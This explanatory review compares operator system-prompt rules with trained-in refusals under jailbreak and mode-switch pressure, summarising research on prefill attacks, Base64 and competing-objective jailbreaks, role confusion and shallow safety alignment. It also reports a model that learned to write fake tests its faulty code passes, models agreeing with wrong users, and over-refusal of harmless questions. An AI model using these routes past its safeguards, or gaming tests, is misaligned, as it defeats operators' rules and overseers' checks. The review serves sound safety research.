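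Kariyappa and Suh therefore have the model check itself, without further training. One method, the parallel input monitor, runs a second copy of the model that looks only for conflicts while the first starts the reply. If the monitor finds a conflict, the software discards the unfinished reply and starts again with a warning added to the conversation. The other method, the sequential output monitor, waits for a complete draft, checks it against the higher-ranking instructions and has the model rewrite it if necessary. This can catch realisation failures, which checking the input cannot, but on ordinary requests it added 48% to Gemma's median response time, compared with 17% for the input monitor.

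In the formatting disputes, checking the draft reduced failures by 81% to 99% across Gemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3. Results were less consistent for attacks, where Claude's monitors often approved replies that quoted the protected phrase while refusing to reveal it. Checking drafts also produced false alarms on 20.8% of Claude's harmless gatekeeper conversations, but none of Gemma's or GPT-5.3's.

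An attacker model then read each reply and revised its message, up to eight times. The input monitor cut the attacker's success by 56% on Gemma, 45% on GPT-5.3, and less on Claude. In nearly all the attacks that still succeeded, the monitor had detected the conflict and the model broke the rule despite the warning, so better detection would do little to stop them.

### Instruction conflicts in OpenAI's system cards

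Developers publish their own test results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, includes a test in which an automated attacker called GPT-Red writes user messages meant to override system or developer instructions. GPT-6 Astra, which preceded the current GPT-6.2, resisted 99.99% of them. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed about 0.05% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

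At these rates, the old picture of user messages overriding the system prompt in half of conflicts no longer describes the strongest models. Persistence still helps an attacker, because if attempts were independent, a user who made a thousand would succeed at least once about 39% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 10% against GPT-6 Astra.

The result depends on GPT-Red, however, which OpenAI also uses to train its models to resist attacks. A person with a different approach might succeed more often. OpenAI describes the model's score on the test as saturated, meaning it is too close to perfect to reveal much further improvement, and gives no separate rate for messages that claim a mode or a privilege. The test also concerns deliberate attempts to override a rule. A model that almost always resists these can still break an operator's rule because it fails to notice that an ordinary request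 conflicts with it. In IH-Benchmark, GPT 5.4 at a medium reasoning setting followed the system prompt in 99.2% of cases when users challenged it openly and 97.0% when they made an indirect request.

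## Comparing prompted and trained-in behaviour under pressure

Users who find that mode-switch prompts override system-prompt restrictions more easily than trained-in behaviour are usually comparing restrictions that also differ in other ways. Suppose a prompt gets a tutoring model to break its rule about hints but not to help with weapons. The cause could be that the hint rule is text in the system prompt, while the weapons refusal is trained into the weights. It could also be the difference in subject, the effort the developer put into the refusal, or a separate filter that blocks weapons requests.

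A fair test would remove these differences. Researchers would make two versions of a tutor from the same model. They would put the rule about hints in one version's system prompt. They would fine-tune the other, training it further on a narrow set of examples until it gave hints instead of answers without such a rule. They would then try both versions with ordinary students and send both the same mode-switch prompts.

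The trial with ordinary students gives each version its own baseline, so a tutor that is worse at the job overall does not appear more vulnerable to mode switching. A command to ignore the system prompt refers to something only one of the tutors relies on, so the testers would also need attacks that don't mention where the rule comes from. Nobody can say how many training examples are equivalent to one sentence of instruction, so the result would hold only for the amount of training the researchers chose.

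No published study appears to have run this test with mode-switch prompts and a real restriction. The users' claim therefore rests on practitioners' experience and indirect evidence. Some tests cover only trained-in behaviour. *Objective Matters* (2026), for instance, applies a "Do Anything Now" persona and a role-play template to fine-tuned models, and GPT-3.5's growing resistance to jailbreak templates during 2023 was not compared with that of a prompted restriction. Other studies compare prompting with training, but they use a different kind of behaviour or pressure.

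### Personas and instructions to drop them

The most direct comparison concerns personality. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) gave three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic and over-apologetic ones and one that subtly harms the user. They described each persona in about ten first-person statements.

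The simplest method was to put the statements in the system prompt. Another was activation steering, which changes the activations, the long lists of numbers a model passes from one layer to the next as it runs. The researchers found the main difference between the activations for replies with and without the persona, then added that difference whenever the model ran. Steering leaves the weights unchanged and adds no text to the conversation.

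The researchers also fine-tuned the models in two stages. In the first, distillation, a larger model answered a set of questions with the persona statements in its system prompt, and the small model answered the same questions without them. Training then made the small model more likely to give the larger model's replies and less likely to give its own. The training examples left out the system prompt, so the small model learned to show the persona without one. In the second stage, introspection, the small model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and held 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself, and the researchers trained it on both.

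Maiya and colleagues tested which personas survived instructions to drop the role. They took 500 ordinary prompts and added one of eight such instructions. One was to ignore any notions of role play and respond in a way that feels true to the model's real identity. Others were to use a neutral tone or to ignore earlier instructions about style. The researchers then used a classifier, a separate small model trained on replies written without this pressure, to predict which of the 11 personas each reply came from. A correct prediction suggests that the persona was still recognisable.

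The personas set by system prompts were "particularly brittle", and the models often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Steering held up much better in Llama and Gemma but did poorly in Qwen. Fine-tuning had the highest average score across the models, and the full training did better than distillation alone.

In a follow-up test, the original model wrote the first reply in its usual voice, and a fine-tuned model then answered the request "Tell me more". The generic first reply makes it natural to continue in the same voice. The researchers scored the classifier from 0 to 1 using F1, a measure that falls when the classifier misses a persona or names the wrong one. The scores for Llama, Qwen and Gemma were 0.95, 0.86 and 0.95 after the full training, and 0.79, 0.66 and 0.84 after distillation alone. Thorough training evidently holds better than brief training, but this test included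 no prompted version.

These results are weaker evidence about restrictions than they may seem, because the 11 personas are manners of speaking and none amounts to a safety rule. The eight instructions also explicitly target role play, which puts unequal pressure on the two kinds of model. For a model with a prompted persona, a request to respond "in the way you would normally" is a request for the generic assistant, but a model trained to be sarcastic arguably obeys it by replying sarcastically, since that is how it normally responds. The requests for a neutral tone are fairer, but the published scores average all eight instructions.

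Mode-switch prompts tell a model to take on a new role, whereas instructions to be natural tell it to stop playing one. A trained persona that withstands those instructions might still give way when a user announces an unrestricted mode.

The system prompt in this experiment could also have been stronger. It described the character and its values but didn't instruct the model to maintain them if a user objected. In IH-Benchmark, models followed a rule more often when the system prompt included such instructions. Durability also has a drawback, since someone who sincerely wants a plain answer from the fine-tuned model may still get a sarcastic one.

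### Rules held by a prompt or by a trained add-on

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, came closer to testing an operator restriction. They chose 20 features that a program can detect in a reply, similar to the formatting rules in conflict tests, and tried to keep four Gemma models from producing them. They enforced each restriction with either a system prompt or a steering vector, a set of numbers trained for the purpose and applied to the model's activations. The users' messages told the model not to follow the system prompt. The score, from 0 to 2, combines how well the reply avoids the forbidden feature, how fluent it is and how well it answers the request.

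| Gemma model | System prompt | Trained steering vector |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | 0.774 | 0.808 |
| 9B | 0.561 | 0.952 |
| 12B | 0.427 | 0.870 |
| 27B | 0.275 | 0.734 |

For the two smaller models, the researchers tried the vector at two layers, and the table shows the better result. At the other layer, the vector scored 0.557 and 0.518, below the system prompt for both models. The vector's advantage is clearer in the larger models, mostly because the system prompt did worse as the models grew. Wu and colleagues suggest that models better at following instructions are also better at following an instruction to ignore their system prompt. That trend may not hold for newer models, which developers train to rank instructions by source.

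In a separate test, users' requests encouraged the forbidden content without telling the model to disregard anything. The system prompt scored higher than the vector on all four models, with 1.258 against 1.031 on the largest. The two tests used different forbidden concepts, so their scores are not strictly comparable, but the prompts' failure under attack was not because they were already bad at suppressing forbidden content.

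This attack, too, refers to something that only the prompted model relies on. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) notes of a similar defence that a user's text has no direct access to a signal the operator adds to the activations. Wu and colleagues' other attack avoids this problem by filling the prompt with example questions and answers that break the rule, a pattern the model tends to continue. On the 12B model, the vector resisted this attack much better than a system prompt in the usual position, but only about as well as one placed after the user's text. Some of the prompt's weakness against this attack therefore came from its position.

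Steering vectors of this kind change the model's activations but not its weights, so they are only a stand-in for a trained-in restriction. In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) also tested trained weights, and they did so with real safety behaviour. They generated about 18,000 documents illustrating the principles in Claude's constitution. Most were advice conversations and stories, and none contained harmful requests or jailbreaks. They used these documents to train small add-ons for Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion weights. The add-ons were either steering vectors or adapters, which are sets of extra weights. The strongest version of the adapter has about 426,000 weights. For comparison, they gave the same model a system prompt that either summarised the constitution or focused on misuse.

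The prompts and the add-ons protected the model about equally well against short attacks in a single message. The researchers then inserted passages from old books between the system prompt and the attack. The add-ons remained effective, but the system prompt helped less as the passages got longer, until the model did worse than with the same passage and no protective prompt.

They also did better against attacks that build up over several turns, raising the rate of successful defence by about 15 percentage points over the unprotected model. A refined version, which subtracted the effects of similar training on documents without ethical content, raised it by about 30 points. The system prompts did much worse than both.

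The refined add-ons also made the model refuse 10 to 18 percentage points more harmless requests, a somewhat larger increase than the system prompts caused. The two methods differed in content as well, since one relied on a short summary and the other on 45 million tokens of examples. The tie on short attacks may be the most relevant result for mode-switch prompts, which usually arrive as a single message. However, most of the short attacks disguised the request, for example as computer code or a question about the past. The two methods might have differed more against prompts that claimed to have changed the model's mode.

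### Cases where training adds little

Training helped much less when the tutoring example was tested with real tutoring models. Zhao, Knežević and Käser (2026), in *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks*, gave several tutors 240 mathematics problems with their solutions and a system prompt telling them to guide the student without revealing the answer. Simulated students then tried to get the answer by demanding it, claiming distress, offering a wrong answer for correction, or arguing that seeing it would help them learn.

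One of the tutors, TutorRL-7B, is a version of Qwen2.5-7B that its developers trained to teach without giving answers away. Against hand-written attacks, TutorRL-7B and the original Qwen each gave away the answer in 75% of conversations. Against a student model that the researchers had fine-tuned for the task, the trained tutor did so in 83% and the original in 82%. The training delayed the failure. In conversations where the tutor gave in, the trained model lasted an average of 7.8 turns against the hand-written attacks and 8.7 against the fine-tuned student, compared with 5.5 and 6.3 for the original.

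Both tutors had the system prompt, so the experiment measures what training adds to a prompt but not how well training works alone. Instructing the original Qwen to reason about its teaching before each reply worked far better than the extra training, reducing the share of answers it gave away under the hand-written attacks from 75% to 22%. The base model also mattered, as GPT-5 withheld answers much more reliably than the small models, though its hints sometimes revealed too much.

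Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, compared prompting and training as ways to make a model resist persuasion. They asked six models yes-or-no questions about general facts, medicine and hate speech, then argued for the wrong answer for up to four turns. They either gave each model a system prompt telling it to maintain correct answers against persuasive arguments, or fine-tuned it on 400 examples of questions where it had previously given in. The table shows how often the models resisted.

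| Model | No defence | System prompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7% | 72.1% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 33.1% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.2% | 41.8% | 41.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.1% | 39.2% | 13.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.1% | 24.5% | 11.5% |

Fine-tuning beat the system prompt in three models, but never by more than about seven points. In the two Llama models it barely helped, and the system prompt did clearly better. The test set had only 100 questions per model, so the smaller gaps may not mean much. When the models also had to state their confidence with each answer, fine-tuning beat the system prompt only in GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.2 3B, and Mistral's score after fine-tuning dropped from 79.3% to 51.2%.

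This comparison meets more of the conditions for a fair test than most because the goal, model and pressure were the same for both methods. It differs from a test of override prompts, though, because the models were defending a factual answer and the user attacked that answer without challenging the instruction to maintain it. The result is still evidence against a general rule that trained-in behaviour withstands pressure better than prompted behaviour. But the training used four hundred examples, far fewer than a developer uses to train refusals, which may be why the Llama models hardly changed.

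### Trained behaviour that depends on the system prompt

Even a trained-in restriction can have more effect under some system prompts than under others. OpenAI, for example, rewarded a model for using metaphors about creatures while playing a nerdy persona, and found in 2026 that the model had begun to mention goblins in unrelated conversations. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) investigates why some trained behaviour spreads while other behaviour stays tied to the prompt used in training.

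They trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B to show four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning concisely, agreeing with users who are wrong, and exploiting flaws in the tests that check a program. For each behaviour they used 15 different system prompts, one at a time, which produced 120 fine-tuned models. They then measured how narrowly each behaviour had taken hold:

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

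After training under the generic prompt "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen mentioned goblins in 56.0% of replies with that prompt and 39.4% with other prompts, a gap (narrowness) of 16.6 percentage points. With three other training prompts, the gap averaged 63.5 points, so the behaviour largely disappeared when the prompt changed.

The researchers explain this with a default persona, the ordinary helpful assistant, which influences the model's behaviour under every prompt. The effects of training that changes this persona should spread widely across prompts, while the effects of training under a prompt that evokes a very different character should stay confined to that prompt. To test this, they compared the model's average activations under each training prompt with those under no added system prompt. The more the two differed before training, the less the trained behaviour tended to spread,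 with a correlation of 0.72 in Qwen and 0.59 in Llama.

Developers can also deliberately limit a behaviour mostly to one system prompt. When the researchers penalised Qwen for departing from its original replies under the default prompt, it still mentioned goblins 61.0% of the time under the training prompt, but only 4.5% under others. A restriction trained this way would be in the weights but still depend almost entirely on the system prompt.

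A smaller experiment in the same study tested what happens when a system prompt conflicts with training. The researchers used the original Qwen3-4B, which refuses harmful requests, and a version they had trained to accept them. They tested each model with no system prompt, with a system prompt instructing it to refuse harmful requests, and with one instructing it to accept them.

| Harmful requests accepted | No system prompt | Told to refuse | Told to accept |
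|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 0% | 76.1% |
| Model trained to accept | 100% | 26.2% | 100% |

In each model, the system prompt overrode most but not all of the trained behaviour. This shows that a prompt can override a small model's training, including its trained refusals. However, developers want the system prompt to have more influence than a user's message, so the experiment cannot show how well a user's mode-switch prompt would work.

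Trained-in behaviour can also override a system prompt. In another experiment, Qwen learned through trial and error to write fake tests that its own faulty programs would pass. It did so in 49.8% of replies under the training prompt and 53.6% under a system prompt that explicitly prohibited it. The contrast with the refusal experiment suggests that whether a prompt overrides training depends on both the behaviour and the training method.

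A system prompt can change how well trained refusals hold up even when it has nothing to do with safety. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) prepared jailbreaks against seven small, mostly older models in their default state, then reused them on the same models with system prompts that described a personality, such as an extraverted or conscientious one. One attack on Llama-2-7B succeeded 2% of the time by default and 58% when the system prompt described a conscientious personality. Personality prompts could also make a model more resistant. Another attack, on Llama-3.1-8B, succeeded 54% of the time by default and only 2% under the most protective of the five personalities.

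For 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one of the five personalities made the attack more successful than it was by default. But about that many would be expected by chance. If the five personalities and the default were all equally likely to have the highest success rate, a personality would have it in five-sixths of cases, or about 17 or 18 of the 21. The size of the largest changes is better evidence. Park and colleagues also tried 15 role prompts that people had shared, on a model that the attack defeated 14% of the time by default. Depending on the prompt, the change in success rate ranged from a fall of 10 percentage points to a rise of 50.

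No personality was consistently safe or dangerous. The conscientious one made Llama-2-7B much less safe under one attack but made little or no difference under the other two. When the researchers made harmful requests without a jailbreak, every model refused them under every system prompt, so the differences appeared only under attack.

An operator who gives a chatbot a friendly character may thus weaken or strengthen its trained refusals without intending to. If the researchers tested the trained tutor only with an empty system prompt, they could not assume that the result would hold with other prompts. For a fair test, they would have to try both tutors with several of the personalities and roles that operators use.

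## What supports an operator's rule and what supports a trained refusal

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) uses π_θ(*y* | *x*) for the probability that a language model with weights θ gives the reply *y* to the input *x*. In a chatbot, *x* consists mainly of the system prompt *s* and the user's message *u*, so the relevant probability is π_θ(*y* | *s*, *u*).

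An operator restriction changes only the system prompt *s*, whereas a trained-in restriction changes the weights θ, so the forbidden reply is unlikely even when *s* is empty. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) illustrates this with Tulu-3, an open model whose fine-tuning data are public. By questioning the model, the researchers recovered many of the topics that its developers had trained it to refuse, including 7 of 11 that treat the model as a person, although the prompt did not list these topics.

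The user controls only *u*, but that can be enough to override an operator's rule, because *s* and *u* are parts of one input and nothing in the calculation guarantees that *s* prevails. A trained refusal also depends on *u*, since it is a learned response to certain kinds of text, and an operator's rule also depends on θ, because it works only if training has taught the model to follow system prompts. But a trained refusal is supported by training on the forbidden subject, while an operator's rule is usually supported only by the model's general habit of following system prompts.

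### A toy model

A made-up example with three numbers shows how much this difference could matter. Let *p* be the probability that the chatbot keeps a restriction, and suppose that

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* − *c*

The left side is the log-odds, which is zero when the chances are even. On the right side, *a* is the trained tendency to refuse this kind of request, *b* is the strength of the rule in the system prompt, and *c* is the pull of the user's mode claim. The values below are illustrative.

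| Restriction | *a* | *b* | Kept without a mode claim (*c* = 0) | Kept with a mode claim (*c* = 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | 4 | 0 | 98% | 82% |
| Operator rule | 0 | 2 | 88% | 38% |
| Stronger operator rule | 0 | 4 | 98% | 82% |
| Trained refusal plus operator rule | 4 | 2 | Over 99% | 97% |

The mode claim has the same strength in every row, but it lowers the figure for the trained refusal by 16 percentage points and the figure for the weaker operator rule by 50. Users could therefore find operator rules much easier to override just because the rules are somewhat weaker to begin with, even if mode claims had no special effect on system prompts. That initial weakness is hard to notice in ordinary use. Raising *b* to 4 removes the difference.

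Real prompts may not work by simple addition. A command to ignore earlier instructions might reduce *b* as well as add to *c*. If it halved *b* from 2 to 1, the operator rule would hold 18% of the time, while the trained refusal would still hold 82%.

In this model, an operator rule is weaker than a trained refusal if *a* or *b* is too low to make up for the other, or if *c* is higher. There is an argument for each of these conditions.

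### Harmless requests give no warning

A request for help with a weapon is recognisably dangerous whatever the system prompt contains. Nothing about an algebra problem marks it as forbidden, so *a* is close to zero and the tutoring chatbot's only reason to refuse is that the rule came from the operator.

In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested rules of this kind by writing system prompts that told 21 specialised assistants, including one for a bank, which questions to answer and which to refuse. They asked each assistant 3,351 harmless but off-topic questions from a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. They also had a language model disguise each question as one about the assistant's subject, without changing the answer.

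| Model | Answered proper questions | Refused plain off-topic questions | Refused disguised questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.3% | 80.4% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |

The results for plain questions show that a system prompt alone can make a model refuse harmless requests. Plain questions do offer one clue, since a physics problem looks out of place in a conversation with a bank. The disguise removes that clue, and the three open models in the table then answered most of the questions. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still refused at least 95%, so the rule is harder to apply without the clue, but a strong model can still apply it. A mode-switch prompt, by contrast, challenges the rule openly.

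A single failure also made later ones more likely. As a human-resources assistant, Llama-3.3 normally refused 99.6% of plain off-topic questions, but only 53.0% after it had answered one disguised question. Its answer to that question was now part of the input and served as an example of breaking the rule.

Lei and colleagues then followed each user message with a reminder to focus on the system prompt, which is similar to raising *b*. Llama-3.3's refusals of disguised questions rose from 4% to 85%, and it still answered 98% of proper questions. But making a rule more prominent can also make a model apply it where it doesn't belong. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller model than Gemini 2.5 Pro, went from refusing 37% of disguised questions to refusing 94%, but the share of proper questions it answered fell from 97% to 57%.

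### Mode claims resemble permitted requests

Users are entitled to change many of a chatbot's defaults, such as its tone. A user can reasonably ask a general-purpose chatbot to stop giving hints and act as a blunt examiner who provides full solutions. A user who sends the same message to the tutor is asking it to break its rule. Only the system prompt distinguishes the two cases, so a model that has learned to go along with such requests may assign a large *c* to a false mode claim.

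Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, point out that developers penalise models for refusing harmless instructions. They also found that Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role play, refused too broadly, rejecting even a harmless question when it came inside a role-play jailbreak. GPT-3.5 similarly refused simple sums in late 2023.

Override prompts remain a problem because they resemble permitted requests. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, tested 56 jailbreak techniques on 32 open models. Role play and prompt injection were among the most effective against recent models, and both look much like ordinary instructions. The study used harmful requests, so its results concern trained refusals, which means the resemblance is a problem for both kinds of restriction. It may be a bigger problem for operator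 rules, because a model that has accepted a role still has a reason to refuse a harmful request but not a harmless one.

### Private rules receive no training of their own

Developers can collect jailbreaks that circulate publicly and train a model to resist them when they accompany requests for weapons or malware. They can't do the same for every operator's rule, because most of these rules are private and many did not exist during training.

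Wei and colleagues' results show that such targeted training can work well against particular prompts but leave a model open to others. They tried shared jailbreak templates with 32 harmful requests that OpenAI and Anthropic had used in their own safety testing. With a developer-mode template, GPT-4 complied with 53% of the requests and Claude v1.3 with none. With a variant that also asked for a rant, GPT-4 complied with 50% and Claude with 9%. But for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the study's 28 attacks succeeded against Claude.

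More recent evidence also suggests that resistance depends on how much work developers put in. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) described two models released six months apart. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute broke the earlier one in about ten minutes with a public attack, but needed more than seven hours to break the later one. Davies attributed the improvement to effort and investment rather than to smarter models. Across models, general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in jailbreak resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies also reported that help with biological misuse took five hours to obtain, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI similarly concluded that every weakness it found belonged to a known class of attack for which defences already existed.

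This effort goes mainly into harms that nearly everyone wants to prevent. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) deliberately covers only such harms and leaves out areas where the right answer depends heavily on context. An operator's ban on giving away algebra solutions could hardly appear in such a shared test, because giving the solution is correct almost everywhere else.

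Safeguards outside the model, such as monitoring, also back up refusals on dangerous subjects, as OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives GPT-6.2 Astra a 1.4% chance of failing in a single jailbreak attempt on chemical weapons, and Gemini 4 Neon a 5.7% chance. These figures cover all the safeguards together, so they may overstate how well the trained refusals would hold alone.

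This argument is limited, though, because developers can train the general habit of following system prompts, which raises *b* even for rules that were not in the training data. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect resistance to attempts to override its instructions suggests that such training can be very effective. An operator's rule therefore need not be weak, though it may still be weaker than a refusal that was trained specifically.

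### Two ways trained refusals fail

Trained refusals have weaknesses of their own. In 2023 Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations that researchers still use, competing objectives and mismatched generalization.

Competing objectives arise because developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. An attacker can write a prompt in which refusing would mean failing at one of the other tasks. For example, the prompt might require the reply to begin with an enthusiastic phrase. The model follows this instruction because it looks harmless, and a refusal would then be an implausible continuation. GPT-4 complied with 22% of harmful requests under this attack, but only 6% when the required opening was a simple greeting. Another attack set rules that excluded the usual wording of a refusal and succeeded 25% of the time. Reversing the rules reduced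 its success to zero.

Mode-switch prompts use the same conflict, often by requiring a label before the character's answer. In the toy model, this raises *c*.

Mismatched generalization arises because a model learns general skills from far more varied text than developers use to teach it to refuse, so it may be able to follow a request in a form that its safety training never covered. Wei and colleagues encoded harmful requests in Base64, a way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. When they also asked for an encoded reply, GPT-4 complied with 34% of the requests. The less capable GPT-3.5 complied with 3%, mostly because it could not understand the encoded text.

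In the toy model, an input in an unfamiliar form lowers *a*. If *a* fell from 4 to 1, the trained refusal would hold 18% of the time against a mode claim with *c* = 2.5, compared with 38% for the original operator rule. A trained refusal can therefore be weaker than an operator's rule when the input differs enough from the training examples.

Both explanations predict that models won't become safe just by getting larger, because more capability doesn't remove the conflict between objectives and gives attackers more ways to phrase a request. Davies reported a weak correlation between capability and resistance, which fits this prediction. But developers have made progress by other means. Li and colleagues found that the three safest of the 32 open models they tested all reason before they reply, and that newer Qwen, GLM and Mistral models were generally safer than their predecessors.

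*Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) notes that ciphers and rare languages probably make a model's answers worse, so using them to get past a refusal may yield little of use. It suggests that such attacks could become more dangerous as models improve. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that less capable models fail mainly at decoding the disguised request, before they can reason about it.

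Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, offer newer support for mismatched generalization. They attacked OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b with combinations of familiar techniques. One technique alone succeeded in one of seven categories of harm (14%), and the full combination succeeded in five (71%). Adding an expert persona to the best pair of techniques made no difference. Shida and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to resist the techniques separately but not together. This evidence is thin, however, because the test covered only seven categories.

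*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok first refused covert testers from the US Government Accountability Office, then gave them information that the office considered viable for planning attacks. The office ran only four tests, too few to estimate a success rate.

### How deep trained refusals go

Qi and colleagues found another weakness, which they call shallow safety alignment. Safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply and has much less effect on what follows. The probability of a harmful answer *h* to a request *x* shows why this matters:

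π_θ(*h* | *x*) = π_θ(*h*₁ | *x*) × π_θ(rest of *h* | *x*, *h*₁)

Here *h*₁ is the first token of the harmful answer. Suppose training reduces the probability of that token to 1% but leaves the probability of the rest of the answer, given that token, at 90%. The model will then give the harmful answer only 0.9% of the time. If something else supplies the first token, the probability rises to 90%.

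Qi and colleagues compared models with and without safety training at each position in a harmful answer. The models' next-token probabilities differed most over the first few tokens. The opening also had a large effect on models without safety training. When the researchers made the base version of Llama-2-7B start its replies with an apology and a refusal, its rate of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. When they started the safety-trained version's replies with 5 to 40 tokens of a harmful answer, it gave a harmful reply 42% to 57% of the time.

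They then fine-tuned the model on examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal. This cut the same attack's success rate to between 3% and 5%, with little loss of general quality. Refusals are therefore shallow because of how developers train them, and developers can change that. But anyone who can train the model further can also remove its refusals easily. Six steps of training on harmful examples raised the original model's rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9%.

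Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain why standard training has this result. A base model already tends to continue a refusal once it has begun, so training examples have little effect on how it predicts the later tokens. They prove that the training signal at a position becomes small as the base model's probability for the next token approaches 1. The probabilities they measured were closer to 0.5, where the bound in their proof is too loose to rule anything out. The measurements fit the explanation, but the proof applies only to an idealised case.

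Lyu and colleagues also showed that a long refusal does not make the rest of a reply safe, since inserting a short harmful phrase partway through the refusal could turn the continuation harmful. This resembles an opposite-mode prompt, except that the researchers inserted the phrase themselves, whereas a user has to get the model to write it.

In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), 72% of GPT-4o's 144 bare refusals were identical, while newer models gave more varied refusals with reasons. The varied wording doesn't prove that the newer models' refusals are deeper. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested 50 open models with no outside filters. They got harmful answers from all of them by writing the beginning of the reply. With five attempts per request, the best single strategy worked for between 74% and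 more than 90% of requests on most of the large recent models. Larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones.

A model with a shallow refusal can still have an internal signal that the text is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that this signal is clear when the tags that normally open the assistant's turn are inserted into the middle of a reply, and that it grows stronger as the harmful text continues. Training can also make the refusal last longer. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged training programme suppressed harmful tokens about three times as strongly in total as the standard method, and most of that advantage persisted well into the reply.

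*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes current safety training as shallow. It proposes that the model assess the request and commit to a decision before replying, which moves the effect of training away from the opening words of the refusal. But when the researchers overwrote the decision, the safety of the reply also changed, so the design still depends heavily on that one step.

The effect of a mode-switch prompt depends on who writes the start of the model's reply. Li and colleagues placed similar encouraging text either at the end of the user's message or at the start of the reply. On recent safety-trained models, the text raised the success rate by only about 3 to 5 percentage points in the user's message, compared with 35 to 41 at the start of the reply. Someone who runs an open model can write the start of the reply directly, and some commercial services let their customers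 do the same. A student typing into the tutor's chat window normally cannot, and has to put the text in their message, where it has much less effect.

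## How models judge whose text they are reading

Ranking instruction sources protects the tutor's rule about hints only if the model recognises that the rule came from the operator and the demand for the answer came from the student. In principle this is easy, because the tags around each message contain special tokens that users cannot produce. If a user types the same characters, the provider's software turns them into ordinary text. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that a model could identify the source of any passage by looking back to the last special token and reading the role name beside it. Even a two-layer network could do this. In ordinary training conversations, however, user messages nearly always sound like user messages and tool outputs look like tool outputs. A model that relies on these cues does almost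 as well in those conversations, so training does not force it to learn the reliable method.

### Role probes

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) investigated which cues models use to judge whose text they are reading. Their term "role confusion" means a model treats text from one source as though it came from another. To measure it, they built role probes, simple classifiers that estimate from a model's activations which role the model has assigned to each token.

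A probe trained on ordinary conversations would not work, because it could recognise user messages by their style as easily as by their tags. For each model, the researchers therefore took 250 passages of general text and wrapped every passage in the tags for each of five roles: system, user, assistant, tool and the model's own reasoning. They ran the model on the resulting 1,250 sequences and recorded the activations *h*ₜ at each token *t* of the passages, leaving out the tags themselves. At each layer they then fitted a linear probe:

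P(role *r* | *h*ₜ) = softmax(*W* *h*ₜ + *b*)ᵣ

The probe computes a weighted sum of a token's activations for each of the five roles, and the softmax function converts these sums into probabilities that add up to 1. Because the same words appear under every tag, the probe can only learn how a tag changes the activations of the text it encloses. Ye and colleagues call a token's probability for the user role its "Userness" and name the other probabilities in the same way.

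They then applied the probes to real conversations. In a gpt-oss-20b chat about growing tomatoes, the model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning on average, and 83% without any tags. When the researchers put the whole conversation inside user tags, the reasoning still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text.

A larger test used 200 conversations and four open models. The table shows how the probes classified user-written text, first under the correct tags and then under tool tags.

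| Model | Userness in user tags | Userness in tool tags | Toolness in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

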